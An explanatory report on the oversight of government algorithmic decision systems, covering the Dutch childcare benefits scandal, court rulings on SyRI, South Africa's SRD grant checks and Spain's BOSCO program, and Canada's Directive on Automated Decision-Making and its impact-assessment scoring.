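Snel resigned in December 2019. The data protection authority published its investigation in July 2020, and a parliamentary inquiry then concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

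### The fines and the supervision that followed

The data protection authority began looking into Toeslagen after a tip in April 2017. In November 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million for keeping Dutch citizens' other nationalities on file without needing them, and for using nationality in the risk model and in fraud searches. It found that both the model and the searches were discriminatory. The minister had accepted all of its findings and said that this should never have happened.

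A larger fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the list held 270,000 people and that the tax office often labelled them wrongly over more than six years. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that the list covered more than benefits and included only some of the parents in the childcare scandal.

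A fine on a ministry comes out of public money, so it probably worries officials less than a similar fine would worry a company. Continuing supervision may have more effect. The authority began a five-year supervision programme at the tax office in April 2024, and in August 2025 it reported that it could not establish whether the office's automated selection tools were lawful. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) lists the authority's concerns: the tax office might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective, it did not regularly investigate whether its tools could discriminate, and it could not always demonstrate that a person made a meaningful judgement after the software selected someone. Discouragingly, the tax office still lacked this evidence more than four years after the cabinet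 fell. The authority asked for a plan by December 2025.

An agency can get some evidence on whether nationality predicts errors by inspecting a random sample of claims as well as the ones its model flags. If foreign and Dutch claimants in the random sample make errors equally often, past inspections give the agency no good reason to treat nationality as a risk factor. The profiling chapter of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) covers such samples.

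### Compensation and the disputed number of victims

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate victims, it expected several thousand. About 69,000 people applied, and the government had assessed almost all the applications by the end of 2025. About 44,000 people received compensation. According to official answers to questions from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government had paid more than €1.7 billion in total by then. Recipients got about €40,400 on average, and about 60% got the minimum of €30,000.

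NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. The government had accepted people as victims if the tax authority stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. According to the sources, many of the parents had received such letters, but politicians blocked officials from checking the records because they feared accusations of mistreating citizens again. The government's audit service confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and were accurate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the number of victims may be nearer 24,000, close to the earlier estimate of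 26,000.

Other families are still waiting for money. Palmen, whose warning the tax authority ignored in 2017, is now the junior minister in charge of the compensation. In September 2026 she told parliament that a foundation handling claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions to the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

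### How the Court of Audit examines an algorithm

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent state body, not a law court. It checks whether the government spends money properly and whether policies work, and it has special legal powers to obtain information. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) contains the five-part framework that it now uses to examine algorithms. The table gives a typical question for each part and a failure that the auditors found when they applied the framework in 2022.

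| Part | A question for the agency | A failure found in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who is responsible for the algorithm, in practice as well as on paper? | Two agencies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Model and data | Does the algorithm work as intended, without bias? | The police did not check a crime-forecasting system for bias |
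| Privacy | Does the agency need these personal data, and has it assessed the consequences of using them? | The passport-photo agency had not assessed the consequences for data protection |
| IT general controls | Who can get into the system and change it? | Six of nine agencies did not know which staff had access |
| Ethics | Does the algorithm treat people fairly, and can they understand and contest the result? | The passport-photo agency could not rule out discrimination |

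The auditors identify what could go wrong with an algorithm and ask questions that would reveal it. For example, the National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge whether passport photos were good enough. One risk was that it might reject good photos of some groups more often than others, so the auditors needed to know whether the office could test the algorithm's judgements for itself. It could not, because an outside supplier had developed and managed the algorithm. The office therefore had no way of knowing whether it was treating everyone fairly. The auditors also consider how complicated the technique is, where the data come from and how much the result affects citizens.

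Auditors using this method would probably have found the nationality indicator in Toeslagen's model, since both the privacy and the bias questions would have led them to it. They would have been less likely to find the rule on full repayment, which was part of the law, not an algorithm.

### The 2022 audit of nine algorithms

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) examined one algorithm from each of nine organisations. The auditors looked for both simple and complex algorithms that were in use, affected citizens or businesses, and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. Because they selected for risk, the results do not show how many government algorithms are faulty.

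Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. One helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments. The algorithms used by the police, the migration directorate and the passport-photo agency each failed several of these requirements. The remaining three, which handled housing benefit, state pensions and business support during the COVID-19 pandemic, had weak IT controls.

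The housing benefit algorithm belonged to Toeslagen, the department behind the childcare scandal. It automatically pays claims that meet every condition, and an official reviews the rest. Loose control over who can open or alter the system is a serious weakness, because someone could corrupt the data unnoticed. But this problem is very different from the one that ruined families, and an agency could fix it while still applying an unfair law.

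The junior minister for digitisation promised immediate action. The police and the migration service were less willing, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their response particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). But the Court did not want agencies simply to switch algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

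### The 2024 survey

Two years later the Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used, and all 70 replied. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 systems, including 167 experiments. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the full Dutch report, counts 120 in regular use. Most organisations had three or fewer. According to NL Times (2024), the police had 23 and the benefits agency UWV had ten, including one that predicts who will be left without income when a benefit ends, so that the agency can offer help.

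For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. They had entered only 5% of the systems in the national algorithm register. The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their own systems as low risk, presumably because European law imposes more duties on high-risk ones.

The survey relied on organisations' own reports and covered only AI, so it would not have included a simple formula such as Robodebt's.

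### Joint guidance from five audit offices

Audit offices have had little guidance on how to examine machine learning. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* is a guide that the German audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, wrote with those of Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. They published it in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It draws on pilot audits and long experience of auditing ordinary software, and includes a spreadsheet of questions for auditors to work through. It warns that developers tend to optimise a numerical measure of performance and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. Toeslagen's model fits this description well, since it was built to predict errors and nobody had properly justified the use of nationality.

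The guide covers only machine learning, whereas the Dutch framework also covers simpler algorithms. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combines the two in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. Its auditors ask, for instance, whether an agency reassesses its algorithm's risks at fixed intervals. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) has had less need for the guide so far. *How to audit artificial intelligence models* explains that NAO auditors were not finding many machine-learning models in government decision-making, though they expected more.

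### What auditors can see and what they cannot compel

The main advantage of an audit office is access. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model file and code of a single system, which the city of Rotterdam used to score people seeking its services. The Court of Audit examined nine systems for one report. It could also see problems that are hard to detect from outside even with the code, such as a missing supplier agreement or the lack of any record of who could log in.

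Access to algorithms doesn't help auditors much if they look in the wrong place or too late. Parents, journalists and members of parliament had exposed the childcare scandal before the Court of Audit published its first report on algorithms, *Understanding algorithms*, on 26 January 2021, eleven days after the cabinet resigned. The Court concluded that predictive algorithms were still under development and had so far had limited impact on citizens. This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been selecting parents for inspection since 2013. Journalists had a different advantage because they could start with the people harmed and work back to the cause.

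The Court of Audit also cannot order an agency to change an algorithm. When the police and the migration service resisted its findings in 2022, it could only urge the responsible minister to press them. The minister may not have much power either. After the 2024 survey, members of parliament asked the junior minister for digitisation whether ministries and agencies could be compelled to act on their AI systems (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen*, 2024). A court, however, can stop the government from using an algorithm, as one in The Hague did in 2020 with SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud.

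## Court rulings on welfare systems in the Netherlands, South Africa and Spain

Courts in the Netherlands, South Africa and Spain have ruled against governments over the software they used to run welfare. The Hague District Court stopped the Dutch system SyRI in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. In January 2025, a South African judge held that automated checks on grant applicants were unconstitutional, but the checks are still running while the government appeals. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a ministry had to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity.

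### SyRI and its secret risk model

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") combined records that different public bodies held about the same people, in order to look for benefit and tax fraud. A city council, for example, could join with the tax authority and ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI on a neighbourhood. The system then worked as follows, according to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020):

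1. The participating bodies sent their records to a foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, education, debts and health insurance.
2. The agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud and flagged people, companies or addresses whose score reached a cut-off.
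3. The agency decoded the flagged cases and sent them to an analysis unit at the labour inspectorate, whose staff decided which ones deserved investigation.
4. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of these to the participating bodies. It could stay in a register for two years.

One sign of possible fraud might be that a person claimed social assistance as a single adult but a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple. A risk report did not prove fraud, and officials could not penalise someone on that basis alone. The government had run five projects under the 2014 law that authorised SyRI, and confirmed in court that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts.

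A coalition of civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First, sued in March 2018. The trade union confederation FNV later joined the case. The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim.

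The court accepted much of the government's argument. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem, that agencies should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. The claimants said that SyRI's projects had not produced results, but the court held that the government did not have to prove in advance that the system worked.

The Dutch government lost because it would not disclose how its model worked. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants suspected it was closer to a self-learning system. The court could not determine who was right because the government had withheld the risk model and its indicators from both the judges and the public. The government also said that inspectors had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check this.

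This was decisive because a government that interferes with private life has to justify doing so. Without seeing the indicators, the court could not tell whether they were good enough evidence of fraud to justify linking so much personal data. It did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it could not rule out that the model picked people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and it found that nobody outside the government could check. A person with a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had produced it.

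The government said it kept the indicators secret because people would change their behaviour if they knew them. This was a reasonable concern. An earlier Dutch project had used water consumption to check benefit recipients' living situations, and anyone who knew that could leave a tap running to raise their usage. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold indicators from the public than from judges or an independent inspector.

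The court did not rule out some secrecy if other safeguards made up for it, but the SyRI law had few. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand. The committee that advised the minister consisted largely of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. Inspectorate staff checked the flagged cases for errors, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was secret too. The law also didn't require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a risk report on them.

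The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represented. It refused to order the government to release the risk models from two projects, noting that a separate administrative procedure existed for that. It also refused to order the destruction of all the data.

### South Africa's automated checks on grant applicants

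South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and has repeatedly extended it. About 8 million adults aged 18 to 59 now receive R370 a month, which is less than half of what the government estimates a person needs for food alone. To qualify, they must have less than R624 a month to live on.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) tests this with two automated checks. One searches for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The databases are often out of date, so someone who lost a job last year may still appear to have one. The other check adds up the money that entered the applicant's bank account that month, regardless of why it arrived. If the total is above R624, SASSA refuses the grant.

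Suppose an applicant earns R300 a month from casual cleaning. This month a neighbour also lends her R250, and her sister sends R200 towards travel to a funeral.

| Deposit | Amount | Amount the bank check counts | Amount that is regular income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning work | R300 | R300 | R300 |
| Loan from a neighbour | R250 | R250 | R0 |
| Gift for funeral travel | R200 | R200 | R0 |
| **Total** | **R750** | **R750: refused** | **R300: eligible** |

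The loan makes her look richer, although she has to pay it back. People who share a bank account with relatives, or hold money for someone else, can have the same problem.

The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a group that campaigns for the right to social security, sued in July 2023. IEJ gathered sworn statements from 79 grant applicants to support the case. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa decided the case, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), in January 2025. The main legal ground was section 27 of the constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance. The state must take reasonable steps, within its available resources, to fulfil that right.

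Judge Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, but held that the protection must be reasonable. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the government argued that applicants should keep their own records up to date. Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also concluded that the government was using the checks to save money by excluding eligible people. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people fell below the income limit but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

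The order made several changes to the rules:

- "Income" would mean money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments.
- "Financial support" would mean other regular money that benefits the recipient and that they have a legal right to receive.
- The regulations that allowed the database and bank checks were invalid.
- People could apply at SASSA's offices as well as online, and could submit new evidence on appeal.
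- Within four months, the government had to produce plans to raise the grant and the income limit, and to fix delays in paying people it had already approved.

Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the claimants' figures of a 33% error rate in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate in appeals. The regulations barred applicants from submitting evidence on appeal that SASSA had not already seen, so an applicant whose database entry was wrong had no good way to prove it. The high rejection rate is therefore very weak evidence that the first decisions were right. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

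Twala's definitions also have a weakness. If a friend voluntarily sends someone R2,000 every month, the recipient has no legal right to the money, so it doesn't count and they could still receive the grant. Twala answered that private generosity does not relieve the state of its duty, but a government with limited money could reasonably want to help people without such friends first. As a fallback, the claimants had proposed that SASSA report to the court on repairing the bank check and disregard its results in the meantime. That might have been more practical than abolishing the check, since bank records are useful evidence if someone asks what the deposits were for.

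### The South African government's appeal

In March 2025 Twala gave the government permission to appeal against the whole judgment. The High Court of South Africa cited the complexity of the case and its importance to the public, but did not concede any error.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's main arguments, as reported by Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, were these:

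- **Cost:** expanding the grant could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, and the High Court had not properly assessed the evidence that this was unaffordable.
- **Separation of powers:** a court should be more reluctant to direct how the government spends money.
- **Fraud and waste:** any reasonable benefit system checks who is entitled to the money, and a system with millions of applicants has to make some compromises.
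- **Practicality:** there are about 15 million people on the SRD system, and replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis".

The Treasury also objected in its written appeal that Twala had treated the SRD as a general anti-poverty grant, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

The arguments about cost and the separation of powers are strongest against the order to plan for a larger grant, because judges are poorly placed to choose between grants, schools and hospitals. Twala acknowledged this and left the amounts to ministers. The same arguments are weaker as a defence of the bank check. If the government cannot afford to pay everyone below R624, it can openly set a lower limit and defend that choice. Counting a loan as income also saves money, but it does so by excluding people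 who happened to borrow that month.

The practical objection is harder to dismiss. About 8.5 million of the 15 million people on the system receive the grant, which leaves some 6.5 million who do not. Even if officials looked only at disputed refusals, they could have an enormous number of cases. The government said that people wrongly excluded because of outdated records can appeal and have the information corrected. That would be a good answer if appeals worked well, but the government had admitted that they were too narrow.

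The judges asked sceptical questions about the online-only application, including how people too poor to buy a phone were supposed to use it. They reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and put a planned replacement on hold until the ruling. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) says that the government has not implemented the High Court's order, and SASSA still checks applicants' bank accounts every month.

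### BOSCO and the right to see source code

In the Spanish case, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, sought access to information about a program and did not ask the court to stop it. Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills, known as the *bono social*. The program, BOSCO, belongs to the ministry for ecological transition and checks whether applicants meet the conditions. Errors in its configuration had affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio asked for its source code, the instructions that programmers write for the computer to carry out.

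The conditions for the discount were already public, but a program can depart from the law it is supposed to apply. For example, the law might give the discount to anyone below a certain income, while the program refuses everyone for whom the tax office has no record. Some of those people may have no record because they earned too little to file a tax return. An applicant would see only the refusal, but a programmer who read the code could find the error and work out who else it affected.

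The government resisted on grounds of copyright and security. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), the foundation Civio calls intellectual property an "excuse" for hiding how programs decide on people's rights. The copyright argument seems weak here, because copyright mainly protects an owner from people who copy or sell its work, and a ministry does not compete with anyone to provide electricity discounts. The argument would be stronger if a private company had written the program and sold it to several governments.

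The security argument against publishing the code is that attackers could find weaknesses in it and use them to break into a system that handles personal data. This is a real risk, but publication also lets outside programmers find and report flaws, and a well-designed program does not store passwords or personal records in its code. If one part of the code were unusually sensitive, the ministry could withhold it and release the rest.

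Civio lost in the lower courts, but Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled in its favour on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The court weighed the interests protected by the exceptions in Spain's transparency law against the interest in access, and decided that the ministry should provide the code. It also treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities, not merely as a principle to guide officials.

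Before the ruling, Spanish lawyers disagreed about whether the public could demand source code, as Madrid's city council notes (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* describes the decision as part of a growing international trend against secrecy in automation. The Spanish decision went further than the SyRI ruling, since the Hague court would not order the release of even two risk models. But the Spanish request was easier to grant. The law already states the conditions for the discount, so knowing BOSCO's code helps few people cheat, whereas fraudsters might have used SyRI's indicators to avoid detection.

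Source code is also most useful for programs that apply fixed rules, as Robodebt's did. With a machine-learning model, the code may show only how the model was trained, and an outsider would also need the trained model and preferably the data. Even for BOSCO, disclosing the code doesn't correct past refusals. Someone still has to find the errors and persuade the ministry to fix them, or go back to court.

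### The strengths and limits of litigation

A court can remove the legal basis for a whole system if the claimant challenges that basis. Robodebt recipients who won at the tribunal had contested only their own debts, but the Dutch and South African claimants challenged the rules themselves, so a single victory could protect millions of people.

Litigation can help even before a judgment, because it forces a government to explain itself. Twala quoted an earlier case about water supply in Johannesburg, in which the city kept revising its policy during the litigation. South Africa's Constitutional Court welcomed the revisions and thought that having to defend the policy in public had exposed its flaws. A government can still resist this pressure if it is willing to lose the case, as the Dutch government did in SyRI.

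People can sue only if they know enough about what was done to them, and SyRI's targets were unlikely to know. Dutch law, however, lets organisations sue on behalf of the people they represent. The court ruled that the claims of two individuals who had joined the case were inadmissible, but the organisations' claims were enough. South African applicants at least knew that SASSA had refused them, and Civio could use a transparency law without showing that BOSCO had harmed it. A country with none of these routes would probably see few such cases, even if its systems were very bad.

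Courts are also slow. The Hague court ruled six years after the SyRI law took effect. In South Africa, the claimants waited 15 months for a hearing and almost three more months for a judgment, and nearly two years after that judgment the checks continue. Such delays are particularly hard on people who need the money for food, because a larger grant in 2028 would come too late for someone whom SASSA wrongly refused in 2023.

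A ruling against one system may also leave similar systems in place. The Hague court struck down the provisions on SyRI but upheld a separate section that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud, so the government could still link records and could try again with a better law. The case did not cover the risk model that the tax authority used in the childcare benefits scandal. The court also did not decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under European data protection law, a question that the European Court of Justice has since considered for credit scores.

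In South Africa, the disputed method has spread while the appeal is pending. IEJ says the Treasury used conditions on SASSA's budget to push the agency to adopt similar bank and database checks for grants to children, disabled people and older people. The High Court's order covers only the SRD regulations, so even if the claimants win the appeal, they may have to challenge the checks again for the other grants.

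## Rules governments set for their own agencies: Canada and the United States

Courts usually examine a system only after it has harmed someone. The Canadian and American governments have tried to act earlier by giving their agencies rules to follow before switching a system on. Canada's rules date from 2019 and are unusually precise, with a points score that determines how much protection people get. The American rules come from the White House budget office, which issued them in 2024 and replaced them a year later. In both countries, the executive wrote the rules for itself and is responsible for enforcing them.

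### Which systems Canada's directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments built or bought after 1 April 2020. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees how the government spends money and runs its departments. The directive is an instruction to departments, not an Act of Parliament.

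The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a fraud score or a computer-written summary of a claimant's file that an officer reads before deciding. The technology need not be AI, so the rules still apply if a department uses a simple points system instead of machine learning.

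About 97 federal institutions have to comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The main gaps are these:

- The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the Act that set it up.
- Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them. Using an old system on a new group of clients counts as a modification, but a security patch doesn't.
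- National security systems are exempt, although the government asks departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.
- Programs that only automate a calculation, or apply a clear rule from the law such as a minimum age of 18, fall outside the directive.

The Canada Revenue Agency's exemption looks unwise after the Dutch childcare scandal, in which a department of the tax authority ran the risk model. Like the Dutch authority, the Canadian agency pays benefits to families, so its mistakes could do similar damage.

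The exclusion for fixed rules makes sense for an age limit, but it assumes that the program follows the law. If Centrelink had been a Canadian department and had believed that the law allowed averaging, it could have classified Robodebt as an automated calculation and skipped the assessment. But Australian officials had devised the averaging method themselves, and the Canadian guide does cover rules that people develop using their own judgement. Whether the directive applied would therefore have depended on whether the law allowed averaging, the same question that the Australian department got wrong. Spain's BOSCO program would raise the same difficulty, because it was meant to apply conditions that the law already sets out.

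Chinook, a tool at Canada's immigration department, is a well-known borderline case. It copies details from visa applications into a spreadsheet so that officers can process many applications at once. The department has maintained that Chinook contains no decision-making algorithm. The current guide covers systems that present information from several sources to an officer, and Chinook seems to fit that description. But the department developed the tool in 2018, so the cut-off date might exempt it.

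A department that finds a requirement too difficult can ask for an exception. It has to explain why it can't comply, get the approval of two of its senior officials, and apply to a government-wide review board.

### How the impact assessment works

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a system and again just before launch, and then publish the final version on the government's open data website. The assessment is an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

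| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System, such as who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, such as whether anyone can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people, including whether they can reverse it | 20 | 52 |
| Data, such as whether the system uses personal information | 16 | 55 |
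| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. An earlier version of the questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was shorter, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

The tool turns the answers into an impact level as follows:

1. It adds up the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
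2. It adds up the points from the mitigation questions.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 points or more out of 77, it takes 15% off the raw impact score.
4. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a department wants a model that judges applications for a disability benefit, and the model gets 90 out of 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, it stays there. With 62, the tool reduces the 90 points to 76.5, or 45%, which lowers the model to Level II. A single point for something like an audit trail can therefore change the level, even though a wrong refusal would hurt an applicant just as much.

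The discount can move any system with between 86 and 99 risk points from Level III to Level II. A system that gets the discount needs about 150 of the 169 risk points to stay at Level IV. Departments can also earn the discount without consulting anyone, because the consultation questions carry only 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the other 67 are enough to pass the threshold.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Secretariat set the points for each question by judging how significant it was compared with the others. Questions about data received slightly more points than questions about the impact on people. This seems a little odd, because a crude formula that needs very little data can still do someone serious harm.

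The scoring is public by design. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which describes an early design, explains that users should be able to see exactly where they accrue risk and where they can reduce it. This helps conscientious teams find their weak spots, but it also shows less conscientious ones which answers would get them to 62 points with the least effort.

### What each level requires

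At every level, departments must test their data and models for bias, monitor the results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the level, and the table lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the directive.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
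| Explanation | A general one, on a website | An individual one with every refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
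| Approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

When the disability benefit model drops from Level III to Level II, the department no longer has to publish documentation about the system, have its staff complete a course or get its top official's approval. Most importantly, the software can refuse the benefit without an official reading the file. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that only Levels III and IV require people to intervene during the process and make the final decision. Applicants still get a notice and an explanation if the department refuses them, and an outside expert still has to review the system.

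Giving departments credit for good safeguards is reasonable because it encourages their use, but the reward here is permission to drop other safeguards. Clean data and strong privacy protection don't make it any safer to refuse a disabled person automatically if the model misclassifies an unusual medical condition. A better reward would be one that matters less to applicants, such as quicker approval for the department.

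The drop from Level II to Level I is smaller on paper but may be worse for oversight. A system with 49 risk points scores 29%, which is Level II. With the mitigation discount, it scores just under 25% and becomes Level I, so it no longer needs a peer review. The department's own answers can therefore remove the review in which an expert could have checked whether it deserved the discount.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has considered raising the minimum requirements. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed notices and staff training at Level I, and approval by a senior official at every level. It also proposed that humans be able to override Level I and II systems, though they still wouldn't have to take part in each decision.

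### When officials don't know the answer

Under the tool's instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it makes a system look safer when officials know less about it.

Suppose the department buys its disability benefit model from a vendor that won't explain how it was trained. Officials can't answer five risk questions whose true answers would add two points each, so they follow the instructions and record zero for all five. The model scores 80 risk points (47%) instead of 90, which drops it to Level II even before any credit for mitigation. If the department had pressed the vendor and got the answers, it would have faced stricter duties.

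The rule may exist because departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they can't know everything. They repeat the assessment before launch, when it is supposed to match the system they built. But the rule applies to both assessments, and some facts will still be unknown at launch, particularly if a vendor keeps them secret. The government could easily reverse the rule for risk questions, so that a department gets the highest score until it finds out the answer. Some early scores would be too high, but officials would then have a good reason to investigate.

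### Peer review by an expert the department chooses

Peer review is the main outside check on the answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks for reviewers with at least five years of relevant work experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience. They can come from universities, other government bodies, civil society groups or private companies.

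The reviewer first compares the department's answers with its documents to confirm the impact level. If they don't match, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The reviewer then considers the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself, and writes a report that separates major problems from minor ones. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. At Level IV, the department needs at least two independent reports.

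An outside review could catch many problems. A competent reviewer of the Dutch childcare model would probably have asked why it used nationality as an indicator. A reviewer could also notice that a department had claimed credit for a bias test it never ran.

But the department picks the reviewer and may pay them. The guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, which the department must manage. A reviewer who hopes for more government work has some reason to be lenient. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, chooses which algorithms it examines and doesn't depend on the agencies for work.

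The reviewer also can't stop a launch. The report goes to the senior official in charge of the program with the department's response, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. The department must publish the review before launch, but it can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report if it has security, privacy or intellectual property concerns. The government encourages departments to publish their responses but doesn't require them to, so a critic may learn that a reviewer found a problem but not why the department went ahead.

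### Four reviews of the directive

The Secretariat must review the directive regularly and had carried out four reviews by 2025. The third led to the most important changes. Under the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments must publish both the impact assessment and the peer review findings before a system goes live. The amendments also strengthened the rules on bias testing and extended the directive to decisions about the government's own employees, such as hiring and security screening. Existing systems had until April 2024 to comply.

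The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more than it achieved. It proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system met the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. The Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records a similar request from participants in an earlier consultation, who asked for open data on whether institutions were complying.

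The government consulted on its proposals between November 2024 and January 2025 and heard from 50 institutions, 29 of them federal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025) gives the government's replies. The government rejected both the signed summaries and the annual overview, partly because the chief information officer, who runs the policy, has no power to monitor compliance. That job belongs to the head of each department. Some participants had also argued that compulsory summaries don't improve compliance.

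They may be right that an official can sign a summary without reading it. But the summaries would at least have given outsiders a list of systems and the name of someone responsible for each one. The government's position is also confusing, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page about the assessment tool still describes the chief information officer's team as responsible for overseeing departments' compliance.

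Several participants wanted an independent body to enforce the directive. The government said it would consider the idea in a later, broader update of its policy. It also put off deciding whether to require independent reviews and consultation with the people affected, and whether the scoring works. Most participants wanted to end the exemption for offices that report directly to Parliament, including the Auditor General, but the government kept it.

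The review did improve the questionnaire. Officials can now explain some of their yes-or-no answers in writing, and it now includes more questions about consultation and human rights. The 2024 proposals included a question on whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as race or disability. A postcode, for example, can reveal a lot about someone's ethnic background.

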